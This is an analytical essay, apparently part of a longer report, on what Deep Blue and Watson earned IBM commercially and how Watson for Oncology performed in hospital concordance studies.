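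Investors had other reasons to buy. IBM had lost nearly $16 billion from 1991 to 1993 and had since recovered. In January 1997 it declared a two-for-one share split, which investors often take as a sign of confidence, and it had already bought back $9.7 billion of its own shares in two years, according to the Los Angeles Times (1997). The Wall Street Journal's *Big Blue returns from the deep as IBM shares revisit '87 record* (1997) presented the new high as the end of that recovery.

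A careful estimate would compare the rise in IBM's shares that day with movements in the rest of the market and in other computer makers' shares. No published study is known to have done this. Adjusted for the split, the jump after the match was $1.50, only about 5 percent of the year's gain. IBM's 1997 annual report shows that its share price climbed from $75.75 to $104.63 that year on the same basis.

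### Did Deep Blue sell computers?

Deep Blue ran on an RS/6000 SP, a computer that IBM also sold to businesses, so the match demonstrated a real product. EBSCO's article claims that supercomputer sales boomed afterwards but gives no figures.

IBM's annual report shows that hardware revenue grew by 4 percent in 1997 after adjustment for exchange rates, which does not suggest a boom. In his letter to shareholders, chief executive Louis Gerstner praised Deep Blue for showing "an IBM energized" by grand challenges, but he also admitted that IBM had to do a better job of strengthening and positioning its servers. He singled out the RS/6000, the line that Deep Blue's victory had advertised, as one of two that still needed attention. The SP, the most powerful member of that family, could have sold well while the smaller machines sold poorly.

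In September 1997 IBM announced that a new processor and better software had made the SP 58 percent faster, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on September 2nd*. Shenoy's article lists some of the uses IBM promoted for the machine, including analyzing basketball statistics for coaches, processing data for the insurance market Lloyd's of London and sifting chemical compounds for drug companies. The chess chips could only play chess, so they would have been no use for any of this work.

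IBM's *Deep Blue* claims that banks and drug developers have widely applied the machine's architecture and that its computing techniques helped others search large databases. IBM founded a Deep Computing Institute in 1999 to work on business and technical problems. It's plausible that IBM learned something useful about dividing work among many processors, but the company's account names no customers and gives no revenue figures, so we can't tell how much of this business depended on the chess project.

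### Why there was no rematch

By October 1997 IBM had refused Kasparov's request for another match and retired Deep Blue from chess. A spokesperson compared the victory to climbing Mount Everest and said it was time to move on. Kasparov said IBM was behaving like an investor who takes his profits and runs. He thought this contradicted IBM's claim that the match was a scientific experiment.

Declining a rematch made commercial sense. A second win would have been less newsworthy than the first, and a loss would have let Kasparov say that the first result was a fluke. IBM would also have had to keep paying the team. Whatever its motive, IBM stopped using its lead in chess about five months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

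IBM assigned the machine to analyzing financial and medical data. It later went to the Smithsonian museum in Washington.

### Hsu's plan for a chess card

Hsu tried to continue without IBM. He left the company in October 1999 and gave a talk at Microsoft a week later. *Dr. Hsu @ Microsoft* (Gasch, 1999), a listener's forum post, reports that he wanted to build a card with a single chess processor for an ordinary PC and to play Kasparov with it in 2001 or 2002. He put his chance of winning at better than 50 percent. The new design would have included null-move pruning, the shortcut that Deep Blue lacked, as an option.

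IBM had given Hsu a license to the Deep Blue chip. In a statement printed in *The Week in Chess 271* (Crowther 2000), he said that getting it had taken over a year and some of his own money, and that he was ready to spend another year and a half on the match. He also said he could build the machine without outside funding, a condition IBM had set for considering the license.

Hsu lacked an agreement with Kasparov. The sponsors Hsu knew wanted the world title to be at stake, but Kasparov's agent, Owen Williams, refused to risk it against an untested opponent. Williams told Hsu to build the machine first and prove it in many games, including games against other programs. In January 2000, after some angry emails, Hsu announced in an open letter that Kasparov was no longer interested. Williams replied that Kasparov was still willing to play a computer under the right conditions and that Hsu had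 misrepresented him. The quotations Williams published support Williams on this point, though Hsu said that a later message had seemed to be a definite no.

Hsu then gave up. *Awaiting foreign flavours* (Quah, 2000) reports from the open letter that he did not consider the existing chip commercially viable. He would have had to redesign it to sell it, and he found it hard to summon the energy without a match to prepare for. He thought a new chess chip might still come as a by-product if he ever built one for shogi (Japanese chess). The biographical entry *Hsu, Feng-Hsiung 1959-* lists his next employers as Compaq and Hewlett-Packard.

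In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu said that if the project had continued, Deep Blue would by then have been a pocket-sized machine that could probably still have beaten Kasparov. He thought the press had lost interest because the best players could no longer beat programs on PCs. The market for a special chip was also disappearing, because anyone who wanted a very strong opponent could buy a program for a computer they already owned.

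### Watson had customers before it had a product

The day after Watson's victory was broadcast, IBM ran an advertisement saying that it was already exploring uses for Watson in health care, finance, law and academia. Customers asked for a Watson of their own, but IBM had little to sell them, according to *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021), a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than a dozen current and former IBM managers and scientists.

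Ferrucci had warned his colleagues that his team had engineered Watson to recognize word patterns and predict quiz answers, and that it might fail a reading test for seven-year-olds. He recalled that this "wasn't the marketing message". He left IBM in 2012.

The first commercial products followed in 2013. One of them helped nurses at the health insurer WellPoint decide whether to approve treatments. These are the main sums from then on:

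| Date | Item | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | Watson's revenue to date | Under $100 million |
| October 2013 | Target for ten years later | $10 billion a year |
| January 2014 | New investment in the Watson Group | $1 billion |
| 2015–2016 | Purchases of health-data companies | Over $4 billion |
| 2022 | Sale of most of Watson Health | Undisclosed, reportedly over $1 billion |

### The $10 billion target

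Virginia Rometty, IBM's chief executive, told her managers on an internal call in October 2013 that she wanted Watson to reach $10 billion in annual revenue within ten years. An executive on the same call said that one of the first big projects, at a cancer hospital in Texas, had been "in a ditch" earlier that year. The *Wall Street Journal* obtained a transcript of the call, and IT Business Edge's *Is IBM Watson Struggling?* summarizes the newspaper's story.

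Accounts of the target differ. ITPro's *IBM creates $1bn Watson business group* describes the $10 billion as revenue over the whole decade, which would average only $1 billion a year, and adds that the head of the Watson division expected $1 billion a year by 2018. But $10 billion a year is the better-supported reading, because ArnoldIT's *IBM Watson Has a Tough Question to Answer* (2014) quotes an MIT Technology Review article that also gives that figure.

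If Watson was earning $100 million a year in 2013, it had to grow a hundredfold in ten years, or about 58 percent a year. Its actual annual revenue was lower, because $100 million was the most it could have earned in total since its launch. Some young software companies grow that fast for a few years, but very few keep it up for a decade.

In January 2014, IBM set up the Watson Group as a separate unit and promised it a further $1 billion, MIT Technology Review's *Facing Doubters, IBM Expands Plans for Watson* (2014) reports. Rob High, the unit's chief technology officer, said IBM had learned enough about the benefits of systems like Watson to think they could go much further in solving business problems.

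Outsiders could not track IBM's progress toward the target after that. In early 2016 IBM split its software business among several new categories in its financial reports, including one called cognitive solutions. It said it wanted to be more transparent but still refused to give a figure for Watson, according to Fortune (2016). It was still not reporting Watson's results in 2021. If Watson had been bringing in close to $10 billion a year, IBM would have had every reason to say so, but it instead emphasized numbers of customers in its public statements from this period.

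### The health-data companies

IBM made its largest bet on health care. It created Watson Health as a separate business in 2015 and spent more than $4 billion on companies that held medical records, billing data and diagnostic images for hundreds of millions of patients. The two largest purchases were Truven Health Analytics, for $2.6 billion in 2016, and Merge Healthcare, for $1 billion in 2015. IBM also bought two smaller companies, Explorys and Phytel. It planned to combine the data from all these companies with Watson's ability to read medical text.

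Lohr wrote in 2021 that IBM would clearly never recover much of this money. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics products to Francisco Partners, an investment firm, which renamed the business Merative. Neither side disclosed the price, but press reports put it at more than $1 billion. If that is roughly right, IBM got back about a quarter of what it had paid. Its loss was smaller than the difference between the two prices, because the companies it had bought already had customers and brought in revenue while IBM owned them.

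These companies had built their databases and imaging software without any help from DeepQA. Most of the money that IBM spent under the name of Watson Health therefore went on businesses that had nothing to do with the machine that won *Jeopardy!*

### How much of DeepQA did IBM sell?

The Watson brand had begun to separate from the quiz system by 2014, when IBM put Watson and its other "cognitive computing" technologies in one group. MIT Technology Review's *Don’t Blame Watson for IBM’s Slide* (2016) mentions the suspicion that IBM was using the famous name to make less revolutionary products look better.

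Speech is a clear example, since the 2011 system could not process it. A few years later, an IBM sales representative offered Watson to a language researcher for analyzing recorded interviews with people who might have autism. The researcher, who describes the offer in Language Log's *Ouch*, had already tried IBM's speech software on such recordings. Neither it nor any other company's software could tell which person was speaking. The representative could not explain what Watson would do that the researcher's group wasn't already doing.

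By 2021 Watson was a collection of software tools that companies used to build their own applications, mostly for routine work such as accounting, payments and customer service. The best known, Watson Assistant, answered customers' inquiries. Lohr traces it to natural language processing, a general ability that Watson also needed for the quiz. But an assistant that handles questions about bills doesn't need DeepQA's elaborate scoring of candidate answers. IBM has not published which parts of DeepQA its products used, but judging by their descriptions, they seem to have kept techniques for analyzing language and dropped most of the pipeline.

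### IBM's defense

IBM has described Watson as a learning journey. Rob Thomas, who ran the Watson business for several years, divided it into three stages: the technical achievement on *Jeopardy!*, a period of experiments with large service contracts, and a shift to selling products. In 2021 IBM said that Watson had 40,000 customers in 20 industries, more than twice as many as four years earlier. These customers were using its products 140 million times a month, up from about 10 million two years before.

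These figures are evidence of real growth, but not of a large business. They work out to 3,500 uses per customer per month, or a little over 100 a day, which a single automated customer-service line could generate. The customer count also doesn't show how much each customer pays.

IBM's technology did better in independent tests. For Lohr's article, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research nonprofit, compared IBM's language tools with those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. On standard tasks such as finding the names of people and places or judging whether a sentence was positive, Watson did as well as the others and sometimes better. The institute's head, Oren Etzioni, said he was surprised. The institute tested only components, so the results do not show that IBM's finished products were as good or as easy to use as its competitors'.

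IBM's shares were more than 10 percent below their level at the time of the *Jeopardy!* victory, while those of the other three companies had risen many times over. Not all of that can be blamed on Watson, but Watson had clearly not become the new source of growth that IBM's managers had expected.

### watsonx

In May 2023 IBM reused the Watson name for watsonx, a set of tools for adapting and running language models, managing their data and monitoring the results. Companies can use IBM's own Granite models or models from other developers. Watsonx does not use the 2011 system's method of answering questions.

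IBM reports its sales in this field as a "generative AI book of business", which it put at more than $12.5 billion in January 2026. That figure is a running total since the middle of 2023. Most of it comes from signed consulting contracts to help companies use AI, rather than from sales of IBM's own AI, and IBM will carry out the work over several years. Spread over two and a half years, the total comes to about $5 billion a year in orders, which is half the amount Rometty wanted in annual revenue by 2023.

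Arvind Krishna, a computer scientist who became IBM's chief executive in 2020, has focused the company on specialized uses of AI and the infrastructure for them, alongside cloud software and quantum computing. Fortune's *Can IBM's CEO teach the elephant to dance again?* (2025) reports that Wall Street approves of the change, but also says that IBM "face-planted" in AI with Watson. IBM now supplies AI services to large companies, but it has not regained the position it seemed to have in 2011, when for many people Watson was synonymous with AI.

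### Why Watson earned so little

Good evidence suggests that IBM started selling Watson before it had a product, and that each customer needed a lot of extra work. Insiders also say IBM chose the wrong first markets. Rivals' cloud platforms probably mattered more in later years. The evidence that losing key researchers hurt Watson is thinner. Neural networks arrived too late to explain the early results.

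Watson's design made extra work necessary, since few customers had anything like the old clues that IBM had used to train it. Companies and researchers who tested Watson reported trouble adapting it to their own data, according to the article that ArnoldIT quotes. At the University of North Carolina, doctors expected an answer machine, and IBM's engineers found the hospital's genetic data messy and incomplete. The former head of its cancer center said the two groups "talked past each other for about a year". Thomas's description of a period of big service contracts also fits this. Software is very profitable when a company can write it once and sell it many times, but projects that need a new team for each customer earn money more slowly.

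IBM made the problem worse by starting with hard tasks. Manoj Saxena, a former general manager of the Watson business, told Lohr that the original goals were admirable but unrealistic. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, had recommended small demonstrations, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug. He says he was told that he didn't understand. IBM chose cancer treatment instead, and its projects there failed or closed. These are the recollections of people explaining a failure, and several of them have an interest in how it looks. But Watson's customer numbers grew once IBM moved to simpler jobs such as customer service, which supports their account.

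IBM's marketing promised more than its products could do. In its television advertisements, Watson chatted with Bob Dylan and Serena Williams, but nothing IBM sold could hold such a conversation. It is harder to show that this reduced sales, because the advertising brought in customers who might never have considered IBM, and some of them stayed. The damage probably came from the expectations the advertising created, as with the doctors in North Carolina. The Language Log writer concluded from his dealings with IBM that most of its researchers understood the technology's limits and that managers were in a hurry to make money from the quiz victory.

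Ferrucci left the year after the match, early enough for his departure to have mattered, but the timing is the only evidence for this explanation. Watson's main problem in 2012 was that its technology did not suit the tasks IBM was promising to do with it, and Ferrucci had already said so without persuading anyone. A related complaint has more support. Current and former insiders told Lohr that people from sales and services had until recently dominated IBM's top management, and that managers who had built products might have seen how closely Watson was fitted to the quiz.

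MIT Technology Review's 2016 article argued that IBM would have been in serious trouble even if Watson had succeeded, because companies were renting computing power over the internet instead of buying IBM's servers and mainframes. This shift explains IBM's decline better than it explains Watson's. But the companies renting out the computing power, above all Amazon, Microsoft and Google, could also sell AI tools to customers whose data they already stored. The Allen Institute's results make this explanation more convincing for the later years, because if IBM's language tools were as good as its rivals' in 2021 and it still trailed them, their quality can't have been the main reason.

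Watson was in commercial difficulty before neural networks made DeepQA's approach obsolete. Its revenue was below $100 million in 2013, and neural networks were still well behind it on *Jeopardy!* clues in 2017. IBM was probably still ahead at the task it had won for most of the 2010s, but the lead earned it little because few customers needed a machine for answering short factual questions. When language models became good enough for the kind of general assistant IBM had advertised, the company had to build its new products on them, and its years of work on DeepQA gave it no obvious head start.

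## Why did Watson not come to lead in cancer care?

Watson never led in cancer care because treating cancer required little of what it did well on *Jeopardy!* On the show, Watson found short facts in a large collection of text. A cancer specialist already knows most of the relevant facts and has to choose a treatment for a particular patient, often when other specialists would choose differently.

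IBM had two main cancer projects. One, at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, cost $62.1 million and never went into clinical use. The other, Watson for Oncology, went on sale in 2015, and more than 200 hospitals used it. Its lists of suggested treatments usually included the one doctors had chosen, but no trial appears to have tested whether using it improved patients' outcomes.

### From quiz clues to patients

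Diagnosis looked like a natural next step for Watson, because a patient's details can point to one disease much as the hints in a quiz clue point to one answer. Popular Science's *IBM’s Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions* (2011) describes a demonstration in which IBM gave Watson a patient's details a few at a time. As IBM added blurred vision, a family history of arthritis and a home in Connecticut, Watson's leading diagnosis changed from uveitis (an inflammation of the eye) to Behçet's disease and then to Lyme disease, with 73 percent confidence.

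A doctor needs more confidence than a quiz player does. If p is the probability that a diagnosis is right, B is the benefit of treating it correctly and H is the harm of treating the wrong disease, then treatment has a positive expected value when

pB − (1 − p)H > 0, or p > H/(B + H)

On an ordinary *Jeopardy!* clue, a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, so a player should answer when more than 50 percent confident. If the wrong treatment does four times as much harm as the right one does good, the threshold rises to 80 percent, so 73 percent confidence is too low and the doctor should order more tests.

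IBM's researchers knew that Watson would have to change for medicine. In *Watson*, Ferrucci, Levas and colleagues (2013) presented a plan for a clinical decision-support system (software that advises doctors) and described the steps for adapting DeepQA to a new field. One change was to let the system ask for more information, which it could not do in a quiz but would need to do when a patient's record lacked an important test. According to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Watson Goes to Med School*, the trainers planned to give Watson incomplete cases so that it would learn to report a low confidence, such as 30 percent, and name the test results that would raise it.

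Watson's main scoring method was a harder problem. It compared the question with passages that contained a candidate answer (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, *WatsonPaths*, 2017). This works when one passage covers most of the question. But a question might describe a patient's tremor and ask which part of the brain is damaged. One text may connect the tremor to Parkinson's disease, and another may connect Parkinson's disease to the substantia nigra, but perhaps no text connects all three. The program then has to reason in steps, and Lally's team built a separate system to do that.

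Recommending treatment resembles answering quiz questions even less. The show's writers had set a correct answer for each of Watson's training clues. Hospital records contain the treatments doctors chose, which may not have been the best ones. The results can take years to appear, and they show only what happened under the treatment given, not how the same patient would have done under another. It is therefore much easier to train a program to imitate doctors than to improve on them.

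### MD Anderson's Oncology Expert Advisor

The University of Texas's MD Anderson approved a small investment in 2012 in the Oncology Expert Advisor, a system meant to recommend treatments and match patients with clinical trials. Lynda Chin, who led the project, wanted it to raise the standard of cancer care worldwide, according to The Medical Republic's *When it comes to medical care, the dreams of artificial intelligence*.

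The university later audited the project. According to the trade magazine CIO's summary of the audit, the team began with myelodysplastic syndrome, a group of blood disorders related to leukemia. After eight months it added five types of leukemia, and two years later it added lung cancer. It took on each new disease before it had a finished product for the first one. Best Practice AI's *MD Anderson Cancer Center project developing automated cancer treatment recommendation system* quotes a *Forbes* report that the pilots MD Anderson had planned at two other hospitals never took place.

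The system also lost access to the hospital's current records. In 2016 MD Anderson replaced its own electronic records system, ClinicStation, with a commercial one called Epic, and nobody updated the Oncology Expert Advisor to work with it. For the quiz, IBM had chosen and prepared Watson's text in advance, but a hospital changes its records system for its own reasons, and any program that reads those records then has to be adapted.

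MD Anderson tested the system in its leukemia department before the project ended in September 2016. IBM agreed with the university that the system was "not ready for human investigational or clinical use", and the auditors noted that doctors were prohibited from using it to treat patients.

By then the project had cost more than $62.1 million, with IBM and the consulting firm PwC as the main contractors. Dworetzky (2017), in *MD Anderson puts IBM Watson project on hold*, reports that the hospital had awarded only one of seven service agreements through a competitive process. That agreement was worth $18.75 million, or 27 percent of the contract fees, so the seven together were worth about $69 million.

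IBM correctly pointed out that the auditors had examined purchasing, not the quality of the system. Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* gives the audit's title as "Special Review of Procurement Procedures", so the audit is good evidence about money and management but weak evidence about medicine. MM&M reports that IBM also told *Forbes* the system had agreed with experts 90 percent of the time and "could have been deployed". That is hard to reconcile with IBM's agreement that the system was not ready for clinical use. A program might match experts on prepared cases and still be useless in a clinic because it can't read the hospital's files.

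### How doctors trained Watson for Oncology

IBM developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. A doctor entered a patient's details and received a list of treatments. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) describes how the program sorted them into three groups: green meant "recommended", yellow "for consideration" and red "not recommended". The program also supplied studies and drug information for each treatment.

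*The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine*, a review in a medical journal, explains that Watson's recommendations came from Sloan Kettering doctors, who told the program how to treat patients with particular characteristics. The program searched the literature for studies to display alongside the advice, but the advice did not come from the literature. IBM nevertheless emphasized how much literature Watson held. By December 2015 the collection had nearly 15 million pages, including more than 200 textbooks and 300 journals, and IBM was adding about 10,000 articles a month.

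Watson for Oncology used DeepQA's text search mostly to find references, and its answers came from the Sloan Kettering doctors who trained it. The program could therefore spread their judgment to other hospitals, but it had no obvious way to do better than they did.

Many of the training cases were invented. According to Advisory Board (2018), Sloan Kettering said it had first used data from real patients and IBM later chose synthetic cases. Invented cases are complete, they can cover rare combinations of features, and doctors can revise them when a new drug appears. However, a doctor who makes up a patient includes only the complications that come to mind, and the program learns that doctor's preferences along with sound medicine.

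Real patients in later studies had complications of this kind. Zhou and colleagues describe a Chinese patient with both lung cancer and active tuberculosis. Watson suggested standard chemotherapy and radiation, which could have let the tuberculosis spread and quickly kill the patient, so the doctors treated the tuberculosis first. In another case, one blood test suggested that a colon cancer patient's kidneys were failing, so Watson ruled out a common drug combination. The doctors repeated the test a week later, got an acceptable result and used the combination.

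### The STAT investigations

In 2017 the medical news site STAT chose to investigate Watson for Oncology because it was further along in hospitals than IBM's other health products. IBM executives had told STAT they wanted every patient to have access to the best care, regardless of location or income, but STAT concluded that this effort had faltered in cancer. Scientific American also published the full report, as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*.

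A year later STAT obtained slides that the deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health had presented in the summer of 2017. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments* (2018) reports that IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". According to the slides, the main cause was the training, which had used a small number of synthetic cases and the opinions of a few specialists for each cancer.

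Best Practice AI's *IBM Health's Watson for Oncology is criticised* repeats an example from press accounts of the slides, in which the program recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a warning against giving it to patients who are bleeding severely. In another part of the slides, quoted in The Daily Beast's *IBM supercomputer suggested unsafe and incorrect cancer treatments*, a doctor at Jupiter Hospital in Florida told IBM that the hospital had bought the product for marketing and in the hope that IBM would achieve its vision.

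Sloan Kettering replied that the unsafe recommendations came from tests of the system, which were meant to find such errors, and that no real patient had received them. IBM said the report was neither accurate nor timely. It said the product now covered 13 types of cancer, that 230 hospitals were using it and that it had supported the care of 84,000 patients, according to Morris (2018). IBM also said it had updated the program over the previous year, adding national guidelines for several cancers.

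The slides are strong evidence that IBM's own experts knew about dangerous mistakes while the company was selling Watson around the world. How often Watson made such mistakes is hard to judge from the slides, because they list bad examples without the number of cases tested. Nobody reported that a patient had been harmed. Studies that compared Watson's advice with doctors' decisions are needed to estimate how good the advice usually was.

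### The Manipal study

The best-known study took place at the Manipal Comprehensive Cancer Center in Bengaluru, India. Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018) compared Watson's advice for 638 breast cancers with the decisions of the hospital's tumor board, a group of 12 to 15 specialists who meet weekly to discuss difficult cases. They measured concordance, the share of cases in which the board's treatment was in Watson's "recommended" or "for consideration" group.

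The paper gives a concordance of 93 percent, and that figure became the product's best advertisement. The first comparison came out much lower:

| Comparison | Cases | Concordance |
|---|---|---|
| Board's original decision, cancer that had not spread | 514 | 79% |
| Board's original decision, cancer that had spread | 124 | 46% |
| Board's original decision, all cases | 638 | 73% |
| After the board's second review | 638 | 93% |

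The figures by stage come from The Hospitalist, and the 73 percent comes from IBM. They are consistent, since 79 percent of 514 cases and 46 percent of 124 cases add up to about 463, or 73 percent of all 638.

The board had made its original decisions between 2014 and 2016, while Watson gave all its advice in 2016. The researchers therefore asked the board to review the cases of disagreement, without telling it what Watson had suggested. In about 130 of the 175 cases, the board now chose a treatment from one of Watson's two groups. IBM took this to mean that Watson had kept up with the science. That is probably true for some patients, because new drugs and evidence had appeared since the board's first decision.

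But the board reviewed only the cases in which it had disagreed with Watson, so the second review could raise the concordance but not lower it. A board that picked at random between two equally good treatments, only one of which was on Watson's list, would agree with Watson half the time. If it then reconsidered the cases of disagreement, still at random, it would agree on half of those too, and the concordance would rise to 75 percent by chance alone. If the Manipal board had also reconsidered the 463 cases of agreement and changed its mind in a tenth of them, the final concordance would have been about 86 percent instead of 93.

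The second review is also good evidence that the right answer changed over time. Within about two years, the same specialists at the same hospital changed their choice for at least a fifth of the patients, so a program trained to match their first decisions would have been wrong in those cases by their later standard.

### Pooled results

Zhou and colleagues combined nine studies from China, India and South Korea, with 2,463 patients. They calculated concordance in two ways, first by accepting both of Watson's groups and then by accepting only its "recommended" treatments. Their counts give these rates:

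| Cancer | Either group | "Recommended" only |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 89% | 61% |
| Colon and rectum | 85% | 55% |
| Lung | 80% | 36% |
| Stomach | 58% | 30% |
| All patients | 84% | 53% |

In some rows, the second column covers more studies than the first, because not every study reported both figures. The paper's text gives 81.5 percent for all patients under the broader definition, but the counts in its table, 1,522 out of 1,807, give 84 percent.

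The choice of definition makes a large difference. Under the broader definition, a program can improve its score by listing more treatments, and one that listed every standard treatment would agree with nearly every doctor. Under the stricter definition, doctors chose something other than Watson's preferred advice for almost half of the patients. This doesn't make the advice wrong, since a treatment listed "for consideration" may be suitable, but the doctor still has to make much of the decision.

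The Korean studies show the same pattern. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) covered 69 patients at a single hospital. Zhou's counts imply that Watson's two groups included the doctors' choice for 60 of them, or 87 percent. When Zhou and colleagues accepted only "recommended" treatments, concordance was 47 percent across this study and a larger Korean one on colon cancer.

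Agreement was generally higher for early cancers than for advanced ones. Under the broader definition, the rate for breast cancer was 91 percent in stages I to III and 82 percent in stage IV, when the cancer has spread to distant organs. For colon and rectal cancer, the rates were 91 and 75 percent. Guidelines are clearer for early disease, and patients with advanced disease have often had several treatments already. For lung cancer, agreement was higher in advanced cases, possibly because the studies included few early ones.

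### Why concordance varied by country

Most of the disagreements between Watson and doctors that researchers explained came from differences in local practice, not errors in Watson's medicine. Sloan Kettering had trained Watson on American practice, and hospitals elsewhere used different drugs. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, found that Watson agreed with doctors in Qingdao, China, on treatment for only 54.5 percent of 235 stomach cancer patients. Of the 107 disagreements, 55 involved a single drug combination that Chinese doctors use routinely and Watson did not offer. Adding it would have raised agreement to 77.9 percent.

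Zhou's review includes a Chinese study of lung cancer with a similar result, in which adding two drugs used in China would have raised the rate from 65.8 to a calculated 93.2 percent. Cost mattered too. Watson recommended trastuzumab for some breast cancers, but many Chinese patients could not afford it and began with ordinary chemotherapy. In South Korea, Watson and the tumor board both recommended regorafenib for some advanced rectal cancers, but patients received an older drug because national insurance didn't cover regorafenib.

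IBM could have fixed many of these disagreements by adding a few drugs to a list, which is easy compared with building Watson. But it would have needed to do this for each country and cancer, and then keep the lists current as drugs and insurance rules changed. Extra work for each customer also hurt Watson in other industries.

Differences between countries don't fully explain the variation in concordance. For lung cancer in China, one study found 65.8 percent concordance, while another, cited in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, found 96.9 percent. At Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, the rate for 250 patients with colorectal cancer was 91 percent, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*. The choice of patients and the strictness of the researchers can affect the rate as much as the program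 does.

One such choice is whether to count the patients Watson could not handle. Tian and colleagues excluded 63 people whose cases were outside its scope. Counting them as failures lowers the rate in Qingdao from 54.5 to 43 percent. The lung cancer researchers also left out 33 of 182 patients, and counting those as failures lowers their rate from 65.8 to about 54 percent. The lower figures are the better guide for a hospital that wants advice on every patient.

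### Tumor boards and individual doctors

IBM's researchers thought that low agreement between Watson and doctors could sometimes reflect weaknesses in the doctors' decisions. *A systematic review of concordance studies using Watson for Oncology* (Draulis, Rhee and colleagues, 2020) covered nine breast cancer studies with 4,427 patients. Watson agreed with tumor boards in 90.7 percent of cases but with individual doctors in only 59.9 percent. The researchers suggested that boards follow the evidence more closely because they combine several kinds of expertise, and that Watson could therefore help doctors who work alone.

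This is plausible, but the comparison is largely between countries. Two Indian studies, both led by Somashekhar, supplied 82 percent of the tumor-board patients. One Chinese study, with 55 percent concordance, supplied 69 percent of the patients treated by individual doctors. The four Thai groups in the review, also treated by individual doctors, averaged about 71 percent concordance. We can't tell how much of the gap comes from doctors working alone and how much from the drugs available in China.

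The review's mean of 78.5 percent for China is also misleading, because it is the unweighted average of four studies with 31, 119, 120 and 1,997 patients. Weighting the studies by number of patients, as the review does for its overall figures, gives about 58 percent.

### Agreement is not benefit

Coiera (2018), writing in *Journal Review* about the Manipal paper, noted that these studies measure how often Watson agrees with a panel of experts. When Watson agrees with a doctor, the patient gets the treatment they would have had anyway. Watson can change the outcome only when it disagrees and the doctor follows its advice, but a concordance study counts those cases as failures.

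High concordance would be more valuable at a hospital without cancer specialists. If Watson reliably gave the same advice as a good tumor board, doctors there could use it as a substitute, which was IBM's stated goal. But the published comparisons mostly come from large hospitals that already had experts. To test the idea, researchers would need to give the program to randomly chosen small hospitals and compare their patients' survival and side effects with those at small hospitals without it. None of the nine studies in Zhou's review was a randomized trial, and no such trial of Watson for Oncology appears to have followed.

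Tian and colleagues came closest to measuring outcomes. Patients whose treatment agreed with Watson's advice survived for an average of 30.0 months, and the others for 16.4 months. After adjustment for stage and two other features of the cancer, the death rate in the first group was 63 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 37 to 78 percent. (The paper's abstract gives a larger difference, which is the figure before adjustment.)

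The doctors had treated all these patients without seeing Watson's advice, so Watson did not cause this difference. Two physicians entered the cases into the program afterwards. The study therefore tests whether patients live longer after treatments that Watson rates as acceptable, and it provides only weak evidence. The patients who did worse were sicker to begin with. Of these patients, 52 percent had cancer in the highest category of lymph-node spread, compared with 38 percent of the others. Adjusting for stage only partly corrects for this.

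The drugs also make it unlikely that the difference in treatment caused the earlier deaths. About half of the patients in the disagreement group received the Chinese combination missing from Watson's list. Tian and colleagues consider that combination as safe and effective as the usual alternatives. If they are right, it can't explain why those patients died so much sooner. Unmeasured differences in health are a more likely reason.

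### Time savings and rival systems

Watson had some practical successes. In a Chinese study of 30 colon cancer patients that Zhou and colleagues cite, doctors got a report from Watson in 7.3 minutes on average, while the tumor board took 15.5 minutes to discuss a case. The difference in total working time is much larger, because a 15.5-minute discussion among ten specialists uses over two and a half hours. However, a hospital saves this time only if the report replaces the discussion, and a Watson report leaves several treatments to choose from. Zhou and colleagues also expected the program to help junior doctors by showing the reasons and evidence for each option, but most of the studies did not test this.

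IBM sold separate products for analyzing genetic data and for matching patients with clinical trials. At the University of North Carolina, where doctors and IBM's engineers had struggled to understand each other, Watson made the same recommendation as human experts for 99 percent of 1,000 cancer diagnoses, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Next Avenue's *Could a Computer Be Better Than Your Doctor?*. The result is impressive and the sample is large, but this again measures agreement with experts.

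Even by that measure, Watson was not clearly ahead of other programs. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a review of computer advice for tumor boards, lists several smaller systems that worked from published guidelines. One of them, MATE, agreed with a breast cancer board in 93.2 percent of cases, the same as Watson's best-known result. Another, OncoDoc2, agreed with a board's decisions in 72.9 percent of cases when the doctors worked without it and 93.4 percent when they used it. That comparison is more informative than Manipal's because it suggests that the program changed the doctors' decisions.

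These studies had different patients and rules, so their results can't be used to rank the programs. Still, despite having the most famous name in AI and billions of dollars to spend, IBM published no result that was clearly beyond what academic teams could achieve by writing down guidelines by hand. On *Jeopardy!* clues, by contrast, Watson had been far ahead of the research systems IBM tested.

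Researchers have since begun to test language models on the same task. *High Concordance Between GPT-4o and Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decisions in Breast Cancer*, a preprint, compares a general-purpose model from OpenAI with a tumor board, much as the Manipal team had done with Watson. *Exploring Large Language Models* (2024) tests AMIE, a conversational system for diagnosis with no special training in breast cancer, on 50 invented patients. The researchers scored AMIE's treatment plans on safety, on how well they summarized the case, and on their advice about surgery, radiation and drugs. They did not count agreements, so a plan could differ from the doctors' choice and still score well.

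## What can a forecaster infer from two cases?

A forecaster can use Deep Blue and Watson to make a starting estimate of how long a new lead will last, before adjusting for anything special about that lead. A simple model based on the two cases gives a 64 percent chance that a lead lasts five years if a rival has to match the original feat closely, and a 28 percent chance if an easier feat will do. These estimates are very weak because, with only two observations, either could easily be off by 30 points.

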